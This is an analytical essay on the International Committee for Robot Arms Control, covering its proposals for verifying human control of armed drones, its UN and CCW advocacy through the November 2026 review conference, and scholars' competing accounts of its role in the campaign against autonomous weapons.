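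In a hypothetical case, a drone destroys a truck at 14:07:30, and a neighbouring country alleges that no human was involved. Investigators obtain the record and calculate its fingerprint, which matches the one deposited that afternoon. The record shows that video of the truck reached the operator at 14:06:50, the operator selected the truck at 14:07:10, and the order to fire followed at 14:07:28. This supports the state's account. If the missile had left before any order, or if no record existed, the state would have to explain itself.

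The scheme has several weaknesses. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody changed the record after the code was deposited, but not that the data were true when the system recorded them. A dishonest state could feed in a false operator command. It could also deny that the drone was its own, or claim that the recorder burned in a crash. Armed forces would be reluctant to show foreigners what their sensors can see. Because the check comes after an attack, it would not stop a country from keeping autonomous software in reserve and switching it on in a major war.

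Another difficulty is that even an honest log could not prove that the imagined operator spent the 38 seconds between first seeing the truck and ordering the shot thinking about who was inside. It could not distinguish a considered decision from Moyes's example of a person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on. Still, under the scheme, a state that wanted to cheat would have to prepare false evidence in advance for every attack, which is considerably harder than denying an accusation.

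### Levels of human control

A record of human control is useful only if states agree on how much control they require. ICRAC addressed this in guidelines that it prepared for diplomats in 2018, using a scale that Sharkey had developed in earlier academic work. The scale has five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting an attack. ICRAC regarded this as the proper standard.
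2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them. ICRAC would accept this only if the person had the time and information to deliberate about each one.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it. ICRAC rejected this because people tend to trust a computer's recommendation, a habit called automation bias.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. ICRAC rejected this too, since the attack goes ahead if the person hesitates.
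5. Software selects a target and attacks without any human involvement.

The scale is stricter than the common demand for a "human in the loop", because ICRAC rejected some systems that cannot fire without a person's approval. Missile defences are an awkward case on this scale, because the operator of a C-RAM gun may have only half a second to overrule it.

The boundary between choosing from a list and approving a recommendation is hard to maintain. If software produces a hundred targets an hour, the person who chooses among them may be doing little more than approving them. In an April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, ICRAC argued that producing targets faster and on a larger scale makes human judgement impossible, or meaningless in practice. Its members also objected to the data behind the lists. Analysts sort people into vague categories such as "affiliates"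 of an armed group, so a system can repeat a poor definition of the enemy quickly and with apparent precision.

ICRAC endorsed the campaign's submission on the subject and presented its own paper as further detail on AI-enabled targeting. The two organisations typically divide the work this way when both address the UN.

### From Geneva to New York

ICRAC's members took these arguments to governments. In November 2013 Bolton urged the CCW's member states to take up autonomous weapons, and the states agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in May 2014. The meeting's mandate was to discuss questions about lethal autonomous weapons, and it did not commit the states to negotiate rules.

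The meeting took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Its chair, the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, invited two of ICRAC's members to speak as experts. The Verge's *UN to debate killer robots* reported that Arkin and Sharkey would debate each other there. ICRAC thus both advocated a ban at the meeting and supplied experts to it. Altmann offered its members' technical help to every government present and pointed out that more than 80% of ICRAC's members held doctorates in their fields or in law.

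In his opening statement for ICRAC, Altmann asked for a legally binding treaty as soon as possible. He also urged states to look beyond "lethal" weapons and beyond war, since police and border guards might use armed robots too. The campaign formally adopted that wider scope six years later.

When a formal group of government experts met in November 2017, ICRAC gave delegates a memorandum that answered common questions. It began by explaining that "artificial intelligence" covers a range of techniques and need not suggest science fiction. At a session in March 2019, Asaro welcomed the talks' shift from defining the technology to discussing how people should control it. That August, ICRAC distributed a paper by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, both listed on its website, on what makes human control "meaningful".

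The May 2025 consultations took place at the UN in New York, outside the CCW. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists ICRAC as a speaker separately from Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch.

Besides his speech on ethics, Asaro delivered ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025). He focused on whether anyone could show that robots reliably did the things Sharkey had told campaigners in 2013 they could not do. He said that nobody yet had the methods to verify and validate such AI systems. Data from past fighting may not fit a new situation, and each major update can disrupt functions already tested. He also warned that generative AI produces false outputs that look accurate, and that developers can manage these errors but not eliminate them.

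The warning about generative AI is less decisive than it sounds, because no army can eliminate soldiers' errors either. The argument about testing is more useful to diplomats, because states would have to show that a weapon works before they field it, and ICRAC would not have to predict what AI will never be able to do.

Bolton, speaking on security, raised states' duty to help victims and clean up contaminated land, which the CCW's experts had not discussed. Recent weapons treaties usually include this duty, but proposals on autonomous weapons had neglected it. He asked who would deal with the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship. He acknowledged that there were few victims so far but wanted states to consider the question before they began to negotiate.

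ICRAC's public record then thins out. In August 2026 the newest item on its home page was still from May 2025.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

By then the CCW's group of experts had a draft text that reflected many of the concerns ICRAC had raised. In a working paper that August, ICRC (2026) supported the draft's requirement for human judgement and control and its ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The draft also required autonomous weapons to operate predictably, reliably, explainably and traceably. Traceability would require records of the general kind that Gubrud and Altmann had proposed in 2013. But the Red Cross, many governments and other campaign members had pressed for similar provisions, so the draft does not prove that ICRAC was their source.

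The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

Support on that scale was not enough because the body decides by consensus. The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November, when states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, and the compromise left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*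 (2026).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it might fall short. The campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026). Altmann had asked the same body in May 2014 to work towards such a treaty.

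## How much the campaign owed to ICRAC

ICRAC proposed a prohibition on autonomous weapons in September 2009, but a coalition to campaign for one formed only in October 2012. Scholars disagree about what changed in between, and none set out to measure ICRAC's contribution. Some credit Human Rights Watch, while others credit a circle of professional campaigners or the scientists themselves.

### What the founders remembered

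At the London conference, Sharkey complained that his work, which he had begun in 2007, two years before ICRAC existed, had been like "shouting down a wind tunnel". He credited the NGOs with raising the issue's profile. Asaro thought the most progress had come in the six months since disarmament campaigners met in New York in October 2012. He had known little about how NGOs worked and, Wareham recorded, had had "no idea the level of sophistication involved".

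Both men were speaking to a room of new allies, which may have made them generous. But they were also admitting that their own efforts had mostly failed, and Altmann separately recalled that few governments responded, which supports their account.

Neither explained why NGOs listened in 2012 when they had not in 2009. Williams did not mention ICRAC when she described how she took up the issue. She was researching an article on drones, and what she read horrified her and made her determined to talk to other NGOs about a ban. Some of that material may have come from ICRAC's members.

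### Human Rights Watch as gatekeeper

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argues that a few well-connected organisations decide which causes get attention. They have the money, staff and reputation that a campaign needs, so smaller groups watch them and follow when one takes up a weapon. If they decline, the issue stays obscure, however dangerous the weapon may be. Carpenter identified Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross as the gatekeepers for weapons. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she called their presence or absence "the single most important variable" in whether a weapons campaign becomes prominent.

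Carpenter's evidence for the years of neglect is unusually good because she was gathering it before anyone knew the neglect would end. She began following autonomous weapons in 2007 and used the lack of a campaign against them as a case study in a later article. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's summary of her findings in *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (2019), autonomous weapons had "zero salience" among humanitarian disarmament groups in 2009, and no NGO had them formally on its agenda in spring 2011. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross had both turned the subject down as "too science-fiction".

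In Carpenter's account, the change began in September 2011, when the president of the Red Cross, Jakob Kellenberger, discussed these weapons in a speech. The bigger change came with Human Rights Watch's report *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. Carpenter called it a watershed the day it appeared, and gave three reasons. First, Human Rights Watch would lend its credibility to what had been a fringe issue. Second, its full report showed that it was committing thought and resources. Third, it had separated killer robots from drones and concentrated on protecting civilians, the argument most likely to reach soldiers and humanitarian lawyers. ICRAC had deliberately linked killer robots with drones, so Carpenter's third reason praised Human Rights Watch for reversing ICRAC's approach.

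Kellenberger's speech is weak evidence. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen point out that he thought a robot's ability to spare civilians would depend on its sensors and programming, and that he asked the audience to consider that such weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties.

The report also came too late to explain why the coalition formed. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter wrote that nine organisations joined the steering committee within a month of the report's publication, but according to the campaign's records, seven of them had agreed to work together a month before it was published. They probably knew that Human Rights Watch was writing a report, so its decision to commit itself may still have influenced them.

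Carpenter dated the first calls for a ban to 2004. On the blog she attributed them, plausibly, to "some members of the scholarly community", but in *World Politics Review* she attributed them to ICRAC, which was founded five years later. The error affects how one judges ICRAC, because if NGOs ignored the scholars for eight years, ICRAC existed for only the last three.

Her account does not settle why Human Rights Watch changed its mind. If ICRAC's work helped persuade it, ICRAC could deserve much of the credit for the campaign even if Human Rights Watch was the gatekeeper.

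### Professional campaigners and their networks

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think the gatekeepers are less powerful than Carpenter supposes. The Red Cross, for example, endorsed a ban on landmines only in February 1994, more than a year after six NGOs had started the campaign for one.

The two researchers compared six disarmament campaigns, from landmines to killer robots. They mapped the links between member organisations' websites to calculate which organisations were most central. They then interviewed people at those organisations and traced individual careers, partly through LinkedIn and Facebook profiles. The same groups, and often the same people, appeared in one campaign after another. Goose was married to Williams, and Wareham had assisted Williams on landmines.

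The researchers call such people "issue-professionals", specialists whose expertise and contacts go with them from one employer to the next. When one campaign winds down, they look for another weapon that suits their skills, and they move early so they can decide how others frame the issue.

Moyes's career suggests a practical reason for the delay. In March 2008 he was interested in campaigning against autonomous weapons once the cluster munitions campaign ended, but he found little support inside his organisation. In 2009 he, Nash and the others who knew how to run a weapons campaign were still busy with cluster munitions, and the treaty banning those weapons did not come into force until August 2010. He and Nash founded Article 36 in 2011 because, as Nash explained, they could not see an existing organisation that would let them take up any weapon they thought needed attention.

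The researchers attribute Human Rights Watch's move to rivalry. Wareham told them in 2017 that autonomous weapons first appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011, which colleagues passed around for about a year "with no particular urgency". On 5 March 2012 Article 36 publicly called for a ban. Human Rights Watch began work soon afterwards, and the researchers think it did so to avoid losing control of the issue. But ICRAC's founders recalled in 2013 that Human Rights Watch had approached them in February 2012, before Article 36's call. If they were right, rivalry may have sped up Human Rights Watch's work but did not prompt it.

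Wareham also recalled that Human Rights Watch first discussed the campaign with NGOs it knew from work on cluster munitions and only later invited Sharkey. The researchers date the founding meeting to 17 November 2012 and leave ICRAC off their list of the seven organisations present. The campaign's records give 19 October and include ICRAC, and Wareham's introduction to Hunt's *Campaigners Kit* (2020) also names ICRAC among the seven founders in October. These records are better evidence of the date and the membership. Wareham may still be right about the order, since Human Rights Watch could have spoken to those NGOs first and still invited Sharkey in time for the October meeting.

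ICRAC had proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons since 2009, and the limits it proposed were for tele-operated ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen therefore make a more serious mistake when they write that ICRAC favoured regulation. They also write that Human Rights Watch and Article 36 preferred a ban because it suited those groups' experience.

The study's data also have limits. Links between websites show who is connected, but not who persuaded whom. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had the highest centrality score in the killer robots campaign, yet in June 2017 its disarmament website contained 28 mentions of killer robots and 228 of "nuclear ban negotiations". The researchers quote several campaigners but nobody from ICRAC. Career histories cannot distinguish ambition from conviction, because someone who cared deeply about civilians might have made the same moves.

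Their explanation of the timing is also hard to disprove, because they expect new campaigns when staff become free but also expect rivalry to produce campaigns when staff are scarce. Two other weapons campaigns were already running in 2012, and Boillot complained that the three were competing for limited funding and attention.

### The scientists' share

Two other scholars give more credit to experts. Bahçecik (2019), in *Civil Society Responds to the AWS*, argued that the advocacy grew out of an "epistemic community" and later expanded to include large organisations such as Human Rights Watch. An epistemic community is a network of specialists who share principles, beliefs about how something works, and a policy goal. ICRAC's founders fit this description well.

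Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, went further and wrote that the AI community "played key roles" in getting arms control NGOs to adopt the issue. This is not strong support for ICRAC's importance, because Belfield was surveying activism from 2013 to 2019, after the NGOs had taken up the issue, and cited only Bahçecik for this claim. The two papers therefore should not count as independent findings.

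Belfield defines the AI community to include NGO workers and people who campaign on the effects of AI, as well as researchers and engineers. The claim that this community helped to bring in the NGOs is therefore partly true by definition. Belfield never mentions ICRAC, and only one of ICRAC's four founders was a roboticist.

The paper is more useful for a list of five conditions, borrowed from earlier research, under which experts tend to persuade governments:

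- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them;
- reliable data exist, and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions;
- the experts act early, or while the questions are still technical;
- they are credible, and more united than their opponents.

Belfield applied these to the AI community after 2013, but they also help explain ICRAC's earlier difficulties. ICRAC acted early on an uncertain question, and its members had relevant expertise. But few people outside the field had heard of the issue, governments hardly responded, and nobody could collect data on the victims of weapons that did not yet exist. Even the experts at the Berlin workshop disagreed. The NGOs could supply publicity and access to diplomats, which were among the things ICRAC most lacked.

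The NGOs also recruited scientists. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that Human Rights Watch had asked him to support the new campaign. The organization wrote that robots might mistake children with toy guns for combatants. Russell was confused at first, and replied that computer scientists might begin with a professional code of conduct.

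### The landmine model

The campaign's founders ran it much like their earlier ones. They demanded a complete ban, and in the early years they argued above all that autonomous weapons would harm civilians. Critics, including a member of ICRAC, later argued that the landmine model did not suit them, because a landmine is a recognisable object that causes a recognisable injury, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a tank or a ship without changing its appearance. Civilian harm was also the argument that better technology could weaken.

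Campaigners noticed some of these problems. Boillot told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the earlier campaigns had relied heavily on victims' experiences, which was impossible for weapons that nobody had used. At a Harvard meeting in May 2018, specialists in humanitarian disarmament warned that the field should not become a "wind-up" machine that applies the same tactics to every weapon.

The critics recommended that campaigners put human dignity first, ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, and press the CCW to decide by majority vote.

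The first recommendation was not entirely new. In November 2012 a reader commenting on Carpenter's blog post had already called claims about what robots cannot do "a weak foundation" for the movement. Carpenter replied that experienced campaigners choose the part of an argument most likely to work on their audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate tied it to human rights and humanitarian law. At the London conference five months later, Goose said the moral argument would ultimately be the most important, and Asaro urged campaigners to rely on human rights. The criticism therefore applies to *Losing Humanity* more than to the campaign as a whole. ICRAC is also partly responsible for the emphasis on civilian harm, because Sharkey's list of concerns began with it.

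The campaign has since moved towards the critics' position on two of the three points, but its position on the third has not changed. Its opposition to "digital dehumanisation" is an argument about dignity, and it now seeks a treaty that combines prohibitions with rules on human control. ICRAC had been making both arguments for years, but Article 36 and the Red Cross had too, so the shift is poor evidence of ICRAC's influence.

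### A campaign without ICRAC, and ICRAC without the campaign

Some campaign would probably have formed without ICRAC. Moyes was interested in the issue before ICRAC existed, Williams came to it through drones, and Human Rights Watch had included it in a planning memo by October 2011. These organisations could also have found other scientists once they had decided to act. Human Rights Watch recruited Russell directly, and Belfield reports that a July 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons eventually gathered 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers, many times more than ICRAC's 2013 call.

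But such a campaign would probably have started later, and with a weaker grasp of the technology. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch both drew on ICRAC's work in 2012, before the coalition formed. The large organisations had known about the subject for years but dismissed it as science fiction, and a roboticist had the expertise to correct them. The length of the delay is a guess. The 2015 letter suggests that many AI researchers would have spoken up within a few years, although the existing campaign may have encouraged them to sign.

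Without ICRAC, Sharkey and Altmann would presumably have gone on warning about these weapons individually. The association added a joint programme, the Berlin workshop and a single body that Human Rights Watch could approach and invite onto a committee. At the UN in May 2025, ICRAC (2025) described itself as "a co-founding member" of the campaign.

There is more evidence about how ICRAC fared without the large organisations, because it worked without them for three years. Governments did not begin the discussion it had asked for in that time, but the CCW's member states agreed to hold one thirteen months after the coalition formed. Writing on Duck of Minerva in 2015, Carpenter attributed the issue's place on the UN agenda to a "savvy and well-organized network" of disarmament NGOs.

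Other events complicate the comparison. The American directive on autonomy in weapons appeared in November 2012, and Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, was due to report on lethal robots to the Human Rights Council in May 2013, so governments might have taken up the subject without a campaign. Even so, ICRAC's members had no experience of running a campaign, and their own testimony gives little reason to think they would have reached the CCW by November 2013 on their own.
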